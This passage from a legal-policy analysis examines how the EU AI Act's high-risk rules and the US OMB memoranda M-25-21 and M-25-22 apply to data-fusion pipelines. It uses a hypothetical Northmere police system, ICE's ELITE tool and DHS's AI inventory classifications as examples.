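The most detailed reading of these provisions is the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, the final version will not bind the courts. Paragraph numbers below refer to the draft.

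Northmere's police are looking for people who keep illegal guns, so their pipeline is close to points 6(d) and 6(e). It is also close to the ban in Article 5(1)(d) on AI systems that predict whether someone will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission explains in paragraph 368 that the ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, as when the police have a reasonable suspicion. Its examples of permitted risk assessment mostly concern people already detained or convicted.

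Northmere's points rule is not limited to such people. A tenant with rent arrears (three points) whom officers have stopped seven times reaches ten points without an arrest. If the pipeline is an AI system, putting that tenant on the map has probably been illegal since the bans took effect in February 2025. Otherwise, neither the ban nor the high-risk rules apply. The police therefore benefit considerably if the pipeline fails the first test. To reach the second test, the analysis from here on assumes that the police score only people they already reasonably suspect of a gun offence.

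Having an officer read the map does not change the classification. Under paragraph 70, only the system's purpose determines whether its use is on the list, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems rather than exempting systems that have it. Putting a person between the software and the result, as Yew and colleagues expected firms to do, therefore achieves little at this stage.

### The purpose that the provider declares

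Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider classifies its own system on this basis before selling it or putting it into service, and market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that enforce the Act) can check the classification afterwards. If a customer uses the system for something else, that use is outside the intended purpose.

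Providers could try to avoid the high-risk category by describing their systems vaguely, and the European Commission has tried to limit this. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes it. Northmere's linkage vendor could therefore not rely on describing its software as a "data quality" tool while showing police customers a case study about finding gun offenders.

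But paragraph 12 works only against vendors whose own materials contradict their declarations. If a vendor really does sell linkage software for cleaning up customer lists, its declaration remains true even after the police connect the software to a points rule.

### Four ways out for a listed system

Under Article 6(3), the filter, a provider can exempt a system with a listed purpose from high-risk status by showing that it meets one of four conditions. The conditions are meant to cover systems that do not "materially influence" a decision. According to the Act's preamble, this means that they have no impact on the substance of the decision, and therefore none on its outcome. The table lists the four conditions with examples from the European Commission's draft.

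| Condition | Example of an exempt system | What would lose the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Converts scanned visa files to text and marks exact duplicates | Ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags errors in finished work | Producing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Compares completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
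| (d) Preparatory task | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the particular case |

The Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also writes in paragraph 88 that there is no separate assessment of whether the system is risky. A system that meets one condition is therefore not classed as high-risk, even if some risk remains.

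Two of Northmere's parts fit the filter well. Recital 53 of the Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, which is what the language model does with addresses. According to paragraph 106, the recital's examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking, so linkage software is probably exempt even if it counts as AI. The points rule and the ranked map would not be exempt, since they score and rank people, but they probably are not AI systems. Each part, assessed separately, therefore probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

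The exemption for linking is the most questionable of these. A preparatory task is supposed to have a very low possible impact on the assessment that follows, but in Northmere a false link can put someone on the map. Linking is harmless preparation if an official later checks each link against the original records. But if the pipeline passes on links without their probabilities, nobody downstream knows which ones to check.

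Providers who use the filter must still write down their assessment before supplying the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps both duties but removes two entries from the registration form: a summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the member states where the system is available. Regulators can still request the full assessment, which includes the reasons, but the public cannot. Registrations of police and border systems go into a section of the database that is closed to the public.

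Registration also misses parts whose declared purpose is not on the list. If the maker of Northmere's language model sells it as an office document reader and consistently excludes police use, the maker doesn't need the filter and has nothing to register.

### Why profiling switches the filter off

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes the term "profiling" from EU data-protection law. According to the European Commission, it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability, behaviour or movements. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement about them. Producing statistics about a group is not profiling either, but applying a group pattern to a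 named person is.

The exception fits the filter's purpose, because the four conditions describe tasks that don't affect the substance of a decision, whereas a profile is already a judgement about the person. The Commission also notes that police profiling can undermine due process, data protection and equal treatment.

This definition does not depend on technique. Northmere's points rule profiles people just as a neural network would, because it automatically assesses how dangerous they are from their arrests, arrears and stops. But Article 6(3) removes the exemption when *the AI system* performs the profiling. The address copier profiles nobody, so it keeps its exemption if it alone is the AI system, but if the AI system is the whole pipeline, the points rule's profiling counts and the exemption is lost. The Act does not specify where the system ends.

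### The rule on split architectures

In paragraph 75, the European Commission proposes classifying several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". It says that "split architectures are assessed as a whole" so that no one can avoid the rules through system design. The test concerns what the parts do together, so it applies even if the designer wasn't trying to avoid the rules.

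Paragraph 90 then withdraws the filter. A part that performs a narrow procedural task, and would be exempt on its own, is high-risk if it belongs to a complex system whose joint outputs materially influence individual decisions in a listed use. (Paragraph 90 refers readers to paragraph 72, which is about listed uses that involve evaluating individual people. The Commission presumably meant 75.)

Under paragraph 76, however, procedural or preparatory functions keep their exemption if they are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and do not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence the examination of a case. The Commission applies the same idea to software that helps officials examine asylum claims. A translation tool can be assessed by itself if an authority puts it into service as a stand-alone product, but the filter does not apply if the tool is a module inside an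 assistant that steers the eligibility assessment.

Paragraph 76 is difficult to reconcile with paragraph 106, where the Commission describes preparatory tasks as ones that add structure to the inputs of a later assessment. Almost any preparatory tool eventually feeds into something that matters, so a strict reading of paragraph 76 would leave condition (d) with hardly anything to exempt. A looser reading would exempt a tool if a person could do without it or could easily notice its mistakes. The draft gives no way to measure either, and a provider who wants the exemption will choose the looser reading.

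The rule also has a rather thin legal basis. Article 6 has no sentence about combinations of systems, so paragraph 75 is the Commission's inference from the Act's purpose, and a provider could challenge it. I expect a court would be sympathetic to the Commission, because otherwise classification would depend on how many systems an engineer divided the design into, but the question is untested in court.

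### A pipeline made only of parts outside the rules

A second Northmere pipeline is an example of how much difference paragraph 75 makes. The city has had twelve unsolved burglaries, and detectives use four tools that the European Commission places outside the high-risk rules.

| Tool | What it does in Northmere | Commission's view of the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crime-linkage system | Compares crime reports and suggests that the twelve burglaries are one series | Outside point 6 |
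| Area crime map | Predicts which neighbourhoods are next, so that police know where to put mobile cameras | Outside point 6, because it concerns places |
| Number-plate readers | Record which cars passed near each burglary | Outside point 6, because they identify vehicles |
| Case-file tool | Collects and pre-sorts past convictions and probation reports | Within point 6(d), but exempt as a preparatory task |

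Two ordinary database queries connect the tools. One finds every car that passed near at least three of the twelve burglaries, and the other looks up the registered keepers. The case-file tool then attaches the keepers' records, and the detectives receive a list of names with their convictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city has 400,000 cars and that 3,000 of them pass a camera during the hours around any one burglary, so a given car has a 0.75% chance of being recorded each time. A single burglary then produces a list of 3,000 cars, which is too long to be useful. By the binomial formula, an innocent car has about a 0.009% chance of being recorded near three or more of the twelve burglaries, which leaves about 35 innocent cars in the whole city. The real number would be higher because commuters drive the same roads every day. Neither tool alone identifies anyone, because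 detectives need the crime-linkage system to know which burglaries to compare and the plate readers to know which cars were nearby.

This pipeline is high-risk under paragraph 75 because it contains several AI systems whose joint output influences a decision about individuals, namely whom to investigate. That use is on the high-risk list, since the Commission says in paragraph 352 that point 6(e) covers software that picks out a list of potential suspects from the population. The case-file tool loses its exemption under paragraph 90, and paragraph 76 doesn't restore it, because the convictions the tool sorts will affect whom the detectives visit first.

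The profiling rule leads to the same result because the processing is automated, uses personal data, and evaluates people's movements to draw a conclusion about them. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission reasons similarly about joining data. A tool that looks for suspicious patterns in bank transactions is outside point 6(e), but it should be high-risk if somebody adds names and account numbers and the system assesses the people behind them.

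The police could try to avoid the high-risk classification by stopping the software one step earlier, so that it prints 35 number plates and no names, and a detective types each plate into the vehicle register. One of the Commission's border examples seems to support this. Software that flags vehicles with unusually long journeys and sends them for a technical inspection is not high-risk, even if guards then check the passengers as a routine consequence. On this view, the burglary pipeline concerns cars, and it is the detective who links them to people.

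I think this argument is weak, though not hopeless. The border example requires the output to serve "strictly as vehicle-level logistics", and nobody in Northmere is interested in the cars themselves. In a neighbouring example, software that uses the same journey data to raise an alert about a named traveller is high-risk, even if a human makes the final assessment. But the two border systems can use the same data and the same calculation. They differ in the form of the output and the purpose the provider has written down, both of which the provider controls.

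### One AI part among ordinary software

The burglary pipeline was an easy case for paragraph 75 because it contained several AI systems. The gun pipeline may contain only one, the address copier, surrounded by software that people designed by hand. If so, the opening of paragraph 75, read literally, does not cover it, because that text applies to combinations of several AI systems.

However, the European Commission goes further in an example under point 7(b), which concerns risk assessment of migrants and travellers. An AI system works out group-level indicators from past data, such as how often travellers on a given route overstay. A separate rules engine applies those indicators to named travellers and flags some for extra checks. Neither module is high-risk alone, because the first produces only statistics and the second is not an AI system. The Commission nevertheless concludes that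 the combined set-up should be high-risk and cannot use the filter. So a set-up can be high-risk even when ordinary software makes the judgements about individuals, if an AI system supplies its inputs.

In the border example, the AI decides which characteristics count as risky, but in Northmere an analyst decided that and the AI only supplies an address. The police could argue that the AI doesn't influence the criteria and that its work is separable, since clerks could do the typing. The best reply is in paragraph 76, where the question is whether a part feeds outputs that materially influence a case. The address does, because it usually determines which resident a police record belongs to. I find this reply stronger, but an authority that treated the Commission's example as the outer limit of the rule could reasonably decide the other way.

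Paragraph 75 applies only to AI systems, so it would no longer cover the gun pipeline if clerks replaced the language model. It would not cover Robodebt under any likely interpretation, and it might not cover a version of SyRI with hand-picked indicators.

### Who is the provider of an assembled pipeline?

If one vendor sells Northmere the complete pipeline under its own name, that vendor is the provider and has to classify it. But the police could instead buy the linkage software, the language model and the map under three contracts and have their own IT staff connect them. No vendor would then have declared a purpose for the combination, and perhaps none would know it exists.

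The police seem to be the provider. They had a new system built and put it into service themselves, and if the combination counts as a single AI system, somebody must have made it. The police might reply that they developed nothing and only connected three products as the manuals describe.

Article 25 deals with the transfer of a provider's duties to someone else, but it fits this situation badly. As the European Commission summarises it, a deployer or other third party can become subject to a provider's duties in three ways:

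- by putting its name on a system that is already high-risk
- by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk
- by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

None of Northmere's purchases was high-risk when it arrived, so only the rule on changes of purpose could apply. It is unclear whether the language model's purpose has changed. The model still copies addresses, as its maker intended, but Article 3(12) includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in a system's purpose, and copying addresses for a gun list is plausibly a different context from copying them for an office archive. The Commission may settle the question in the separate guidelines on Article 25 that it is preparing.

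The answer matters because a provider needs information that only its suppliers have. Northmere's police would have to document the error rate of a language model that they did not train. The European Union's 2026 amendment lists what the original provider must give a new one after a transfer under Article 25: adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also makes breaching this duty punishable by a fine. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Most suppliers have a strong incentive to put that sentence in their contracts, and the police would then take on the provider's duties without any right to the documents.

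A second duty in Article 25 is more useful for pipelines because it is not limited to AI. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for the system, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. This would cover the vendor of a plain database, but not suppliers of software that is publicly available under a free and open-source licence, such as Splink, although the police could at least read its code.

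Under Article 80 of the Act, regulators can re-examine a provider's classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. In Northmere, though, each of the three vendors may have classified its own product correctly. A regulator would first have to discover that the police had joined the products. The EU database is unlikely to reveal this because, of the four tools in the burglary pipeline, only the case-file tool would need an entry, and that entry would describe a program that sorts convictions.

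### Sectors and dates that fall outside

Some pipelines escape the high-risk rules whatever their parts. Article 2(3) excludes systems that anyone supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. According to the European Commission, a system that the provider intends for both police and intelligence services is high-risk if its use is on the list, but the intelligence service has no duties as a deployer. The rules also cover a pipeline that the police and an intelligence service build together, so far as it serves law enforcement. A harder case is an intelligence service that runs its own pipeline and passes names to the police. The service would say that its purpose is national security alone, and an outsider would have trouble showing otherwise.

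Point 6 is also limited to criminal law enforcement. It does not cover tax and customs offices that link the same registers for administrative purposes, unless they use the system to detect crimes. When an accounting firm screens its clients to comply with anti-money-laundering law, it acts on its own behalf, not for the police, so its software is not high-risk under point 6 either.

For everyone else, the high-risk rules for Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment delayed them, mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

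The European Union rewrote Article 111(2) so that a high-risk system in service before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The table combines these rules with those for the EU's own databases.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system with an Annex III use | From 2 December 2027 |
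| Public authority's system, in service before that date | After a significant design change, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Private firm's system, in service before that date | Only after a significant design change |
| AI component of a large EU border or police database, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| System used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Never |

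A lender with an old scoring system could therefore run it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. The vendor can also keep selling it, because under recital 39 of the amendment the grace period covers every further unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The bans in Article 5 have no such grace period.

It is unclear what counts as a significant design change in a pipeline. Suppose Northmere's police have linked only arrest and benefits records since 2026, and add the housing register in 2028. No program has changed, and the language model copies addresses as before, but the register supplies the addresses that decide most matches. An assessor who looks only at the AI component will find no change, while one who looks at the whole pipeline ought to find a large one. In paragraph 75, the Commission applies its whole-system reading to whether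 a system is high-risk, but does not extend it to whether a design change is significant.

The EU's own databases are an example of how these rules combine. ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, is designed to screen visa-exempt visitors before they travel. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, software compares each application with border, police and Interpol databases. It then applies "screening rules", which compare details such as the applicant's age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation with risk indicators set by a unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. A match sends the application to an official, who decides whether to refuse it.

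ETIAS is a data-fusion pipeline, and the 2018 regulation describes its screening rules as an algorithm that enables profiling. Whether the AI Act covers them depends first on where the indicators come from. If officials choose the indicators by hand from statistics, the screening rules are fixed and human-written, and may well fail the first test. If an AI system finds the indicators in past data, ETIAS would closely resemble the Commission's border example, in which a statistical module feeds an ordinary rules engine. The whole system would then be high-risk and could not use the filter. In that case, if the AI component is in service before 2 August 2027, the authorities have until 31 December 2030 to bring it into line with the Act.

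## US federal rules on using and buying AI

The US federal rules closest to the AI Act are instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). On 3 April 2025, OMB sent federal agencies two memoranda, replacing two from the Biden administration. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, governs how they buy it. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, describes M-25-21 as similar in content to its predecessor but more flexible, leaving more to each agency.

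The memoranda bind only federal agencies. OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a federal system cannot enforce it in court. Northmere's police force would have no duties under either memorandum because it belongs to a city. To see how the rules treat a pipeline like Northmere's, suppose a federal police agency runs it.

### What counts as AI

M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The statute lists five kinds of thing that the term includes:

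- systems that work in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learn from data and improve
- systems that solve tasks for which a person would need perception, thought, planning, learning or communication
- systems designed to think or act like a person, such as neural networks
- techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task
- systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals by planning and reasoning

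On its own, this list would cover much ordinary software. A clerk has to think to decide whether two records describe the same person, so even Northmere's linkage program, which uses hand-typed weights, could count as a system that does a task requiring thought.

OMB narrows the list in its interpretive notes. It excludes systems whose "behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", such as robotic process automation (software that repeats routine office tasks, like copying figures between forms). It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. But it tells agencies that no system is "too simple to qualify as covered AI" for lack of technical complexity. A system can be covered even if it has few parameters, a basic type of model or a small training set, and whether or not a person oversees it.

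Together, these notes define AI by whether a system learns from data, regardless of its complexity, so a regression with five fitted weights is AI and a book of ten thousand hand-written rules is not. The European Commission left the status of logistic regression in dispute, but under M-25-21 both of Poretschkin's credit scorecards would be AI, regardless of who chose the income bands. Splink would be too, because it estimates its weights from the records. The Commission names expert systems as AI, while OMB's exclusion seems to remove them, although the statute's mention of reasoning could bring them in.

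The rule that Northmere's data scientist copied from a model, before deleting the model, is still hard to classify. A person typed it in, but a number that a model produced is not obviously "human-defined". An agency that kept only the rule would have no record of where the number came from, so the question might never arise.

### Parts in one memorandum, systems in the other

OMB's memo M-25-21 applies to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", but not to the whole of an information system that incorporates AI. Coverage is therefore decided component by component. The Commission's draft rule on split architectures does nearly the reverse, classifying connected AI systems by their joint effect.

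In Northmere, only the copying of addresses from scanned charge sheets implements AI. The joined registers, the points rule and the map are covered only if they are "reliant" on that copying. On a broad reading they are, because the linkage software uses the copied addresses, the points rule uses the links, and the map uses the points. On a narrow reading, a function relies on AI only if it could not run without it, and Northmere's linkage would run just as well on addresses typed by clerks.

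OMB gives no example to settle this. The narrow reading fits the rest of the sentence better. Almost every step in a pipeline uses the output of an earlier one, so the broad reading would often cover the entire system, which OMB set out to avoid. But under the narrow reading, the word "reliant" would cover little, since few functions in a pipeline are impossible without AI.

The purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, applies to AI systems, a term OMB takes from another statute, the Advancing American AI Act. The term covers software built mainly to provide AI and also software in which an AI capability "is integrated into another system or agency business process". If the agency buys Northmere's pipeline as one product, M-25-22 therefore covers all of it, including the registers and map. Once the product is running, M-25-21 covers only the part that copies addresses and whatever relies on it. If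 the agency buys the map under a separate contract, that contract includes no AI and probably falls outside both memoranda.

### What the memoranda leave out

The statutory definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, and gives word processors and map navigation systems as examples. Under M-25-22, an agency that wants to use this exclusion has to consider whether the product is widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes besides AI. A word processor that suggests spellings qualifies, but one that people use mainly for its AI probably does not. Northmere's ranked map might qualify if it were a standard mapping program with a small AI feature, but the address copier would not, because it has no purpose besides AI.

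Neither memorandum covers AI that is a component of a national security system, broadly a system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. An address copier inside a military targeting system, for example, is exempt because of the system around it. In civilian government, however, the effects of the whole system do not bring its non-AI parts under M-25-21.

The intelligence agencies are exempt from M-25-22 and from M-25-21's safeguards for high-impact AI, even for systems that are not national security systems. The Defense Department must follow those safeguards outside national security systems, but it does not have to list its individual uses of AI.

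An agency can also skip the safeguards for a pilot programme of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot and people can opt out where possible. The officer can waive individual safeguards for a particular use after finding in writing that they would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. M-25-22 also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use while doing a job if the contract does not require it.

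### High-impact AI and the principal-basis test

The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. This is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, access to housing or credit, health and public safety. An agency with a high-impact use must:

- test the system before deployment
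- write an impact assessment and have someone uninvolved in development review it
- monitor performance and train the operators
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI. After that, they had to stop using any that did not comply, unless it had a waiver or was part of an exempt pilot.

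Northmere's map would plainly pass the "principal basis" test if it were AI, since the officer has little else to go on. It is less clear whether the address copier passes. The address settles most matches, so if "a principal basis" means something without which the decision would have been different, the copied address qualifies for almost everyone on the list. If it means the reason an officer would give for the visit, the address does not qualify, because the officer would mention arrests and points. Ordinary usage favours the second meaning, even though a misread address can send the police to the wrong door.

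OMB explains in a footnote that an agency may integrate AI into a "decision or activity pipeline" in a sensitive area without the AI being high-impact, because the AI's own output may not be a principal basis for the decision. The EU's test of material influence is similar, but OMB considers "the AI's specific output" rather than a joint output.

Some of OMB's other wording is broader. It defines the risks of using AI to include cases in which the AI "merely informs" a decision, and it allows an agency to classify a use as high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. Also, *a* principal basis need not be the only one, or the largest. But a footnote in the purchasing memorandum attributes to M-25-21 a definition that requires AI to be "the primary basis", which would allow only one. The difference looks like a drafting slip, but it matters for pipelines, where many parts contribute to the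 result and hardly any of them could be called *the* basis for it.

OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The law-enforcement category includes risk assessments of individuals, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, tracking vehicles over time and tracking people's physical location. Other categories include risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry to the US and detecting fraud in government benefits. If a trained model had produced Northmere's points, the federal agency running it would have had to start by presuming that the use was high-impact.

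An agency can rebut the presumption without outside approval. An official sends the chief AI officer written documentation that the use does not meet the definition, and OMB can ask to see it. M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification.

Read literally, the presumption has very little effect. OMB applies it to the use of AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision", so an agency would have to concede that its AI plays that role, which is the hardest point, before the presumption applied. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reads it more broadly. It has accepted the presumption for dozens of systems and then rebutted it, usually on the ground that the AI only supports a decision.

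### ELITE: a map in the press, an address in the inventory

DHS applied this reasoning to a real pipeline much like Northmere's. Its Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency (ICE) uses Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), which Palantir built.

Journalists have described the whole tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, draws on internal ICE material and an official's testimony. It describes a program that maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the address data come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other government agencies. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes ELITE as part of a larger set of Palantir systems for analysis and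 case management.

ICE also uses the map to decide where to send officers. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a critical blog post, quotes Oregon court testimony that 404 Media obtained. In it, an ICE official said officers would not go to a house with a single pin and a likelihood of "like 10 percent" that the person lived there, but would go to "a more dense population".

Density matters so much because many unlikely addresses in one building can together make the building look like a good choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building has twenty pins, each with an independent 10% chance of being its target's current address. The probability that at least one target lives there is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, even though no single address is worth a visit. On average, eighteen of the twenty addresses are wrong, and officers arrive at a building where most of the residents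 may have nothing to do with the map.

The inventory entry describes a much narrower tool. According to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ELITE's AI uses commercial language models to extract hard-to-read addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, and their use "is limited to address extraction from criminal records". The entry lists the tool as operational from 7 June 2025 and does not mention a map, a dossier or a confidence score. DHS classified the use as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

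DHS gave three reasons. First, ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Second, officers review and validate the outputs before acting. Third, enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation, which includes checking the source of the outputs.

If M-25-21 applies only to the step that reads addresses, the department's conclusion is a defensible use of OMB's footnote on pipelines. An officer who arrests somebody does so because of that person's immigration status or record, and a standardised address is a means of finding them. Other features of the case weaken the argument:

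- The entry itself gives two descriptions of the output. Where DHS had to describe the system's outputs, it wrote "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses". A lead is closer to a principal basis for a visit than an address is.
- Human review cannot decide the classification by itself, because OMB allows a use to be high-impact with or without human oversight. It is relevant only as evidence of how little the AI's output weighs. Checking an address against a warrant also shows only that the model copied it correctly. If the person moved away two years ago, a perfect copy still leads to somebody else's home.
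- OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when it feeds an interaction that directly informs an agency decision, although a translation, like an address, is an intermediate step. DHS classifies ICE's own real-time translation tool as high-impact.

Whether the confidence score counts as AI could change the answer. If Palantir fitted the score to past data, it is AI under OMB's "too simple" note, however basic the formula. It would then be a second AI function with a much stronger claim to be a principal basis, since officers use it to choose where to go, according to the Oregon testimony. If someone wrote the formula by hand, the score is not AI, and M-25-21 covers it only through the word "reliant". The inventory entry states that the language models only extract addresses, which is consistent with either possibility.

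Critics have mostly objected to the gap between the two descriptions. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) write that the department's account conflicts with the reporting, and that ICE uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas as well as individuals. They add that the public still does not know the tool's exact data sources, its accuracy or its role in stops and arrests. In FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring to see". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution focused instead on the rule, calling the principal-basis test "a pretty high definitional bar".

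Wirtschafter's explanation is probably more useful to anyone who wants to change the outcome. Even a conscientious DHS official who followed the scope sentence and the footnote could have reached the same classification, and M-25-21 would then not have required anyone to test the map, monitor the scores or offer an appeal. If ICE replaced the language models with typists, the tool might drop out of the inventory.

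Other laws apply to ELITE whether or not it uses AI, including US limits on matching government databases and a duty to assess effects on privacy. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for ELITE, and that ICE let new recruits use the tool before they had passed background checks. An impact assessment under M-25-21 must cover effects on privacy, so it might have caught both problems, but DHS's classification meant that ICE did not need one.

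### What the Homeland Security inventory counts

Federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. DHS posted its 2025 list, which had 238 entries, on 28 January 2026. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), 86 entries concerned law enforcement, and 35 of those were high-impact. FedScoop counted only active cases and got lower figures. The table compares FedScoop's figures with one count of the whole list.

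| Classification, January 2026 | All entries | Active entries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | 49 | 46 | 3 |
| Not high-impact | 134 | 108 | 26 |
| Total | 238 | 205 | 33 |

The 33 extra entries are probably uses that DHS had stopped. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to keep a retired use on the list for one more year. DHS exempted nearly half of the uses that were high-impact or presumed to be (49 of 104 overall, and 46 of the 97 active ones).

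These figures do not measure how many systems DHS runs or how powerful they are. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI, so one platform can appear several times and a platform without AI does not appear. ICE has three new entries for Palantir products, which cover ELITE, the processing of tips from the public, and a coding assistant. In the tip-processing entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model summarises and categorises each tip so that staff can act faster on urgent ones. DHS classed this use as not high-impact, without first presuming that it was high-impact. If a tip later became a lead on a map, neither this entry nor ELITE's would show the connection.

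OMB tries to stop agencies from hiding AI inside larger products by requiring them to list AI embedded in other systems and to err on the side of inclusion when in doubt. But agencies may report twenty common uses of commercial AI collectively, as long as none is high-impact. The twenty include searching agency information with a retrieval system and drawing charts of data for reports. Those descriptions also fit two stages of a data-fusion pipeline, so an agency that described a commercial search tool in modest terms could report it in just one line on a shared form.

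The classification also determines how much the public learns. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry lists the app, which compares faces and fingerprints with government records, as high-impact. OMB therefore requires DHS to report on its testing, monitoring and appeals, and in January FedScoop could see that ICE had been using the app since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. Comparable information was not visible for ELITE, because OMB requires these fields only for deployed high-impact uses, so Mobile Fortify's entry looked worse even though more rules applied to it.

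DHS revised the list in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for the safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information on high-impact uses and changed the status of several.

One of these was the Consular Consolidated Database, which DHS moved from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". Immigration officers search it when screening visa applications, and it uses facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS argued that the database's outputs are not a principal basis for any decision, and that the tool is an advanced search function for data about visa applicants.

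The fact that a fusion system is used for search is a weak reason to treat it as low-risk. When an officer looks up a known applicant by reference number, the search hardly affects the decision, because the officer has the file in hand. A facial-recognition search is closer to record linkage, because the software selects other records that might belong to the same person. The officer can catch a false match, which brings up a stranger's history, by comparing the photographs, but has no way to notice a missed match. The strength of the department's argument depends on which kind of search officers mostly run, and the justification, as FedScoop reports it, does not distinguish between them.

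DHS gave a reason for its change, but Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency that runs border checks, gave none when it made the same change for a mobile identity tool for travellers. It also erased the safeguards it had previously reported. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights policy group, complained to FedScoop that "the file gets thinner" once DHS lowers its estimate of a system's risk. OMB's reporting instructions may contribute to this. They list every field that an inventory entry may need, but include none for why an agency decided that a use presumed to be high-impact was not, although M-25-21 requires agencies to publish those reasons.

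ICE moved its licence-plate capture tool, operational since September 2025, back from deployed to pilot and deleted the tool's safeguard fields. A pilot is exempt from the safeguards only if it is limited in scale and duration, and ICE did not explain what had been scaled back. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, reclassified a screening tool called "Answer Engine" as high-impact.

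ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Nothing suggests that ICE replaced it with a hand-written points table, but such a table could rate the same people for the same purpose without having to appear in the inventory.

### What the purchasing rules add

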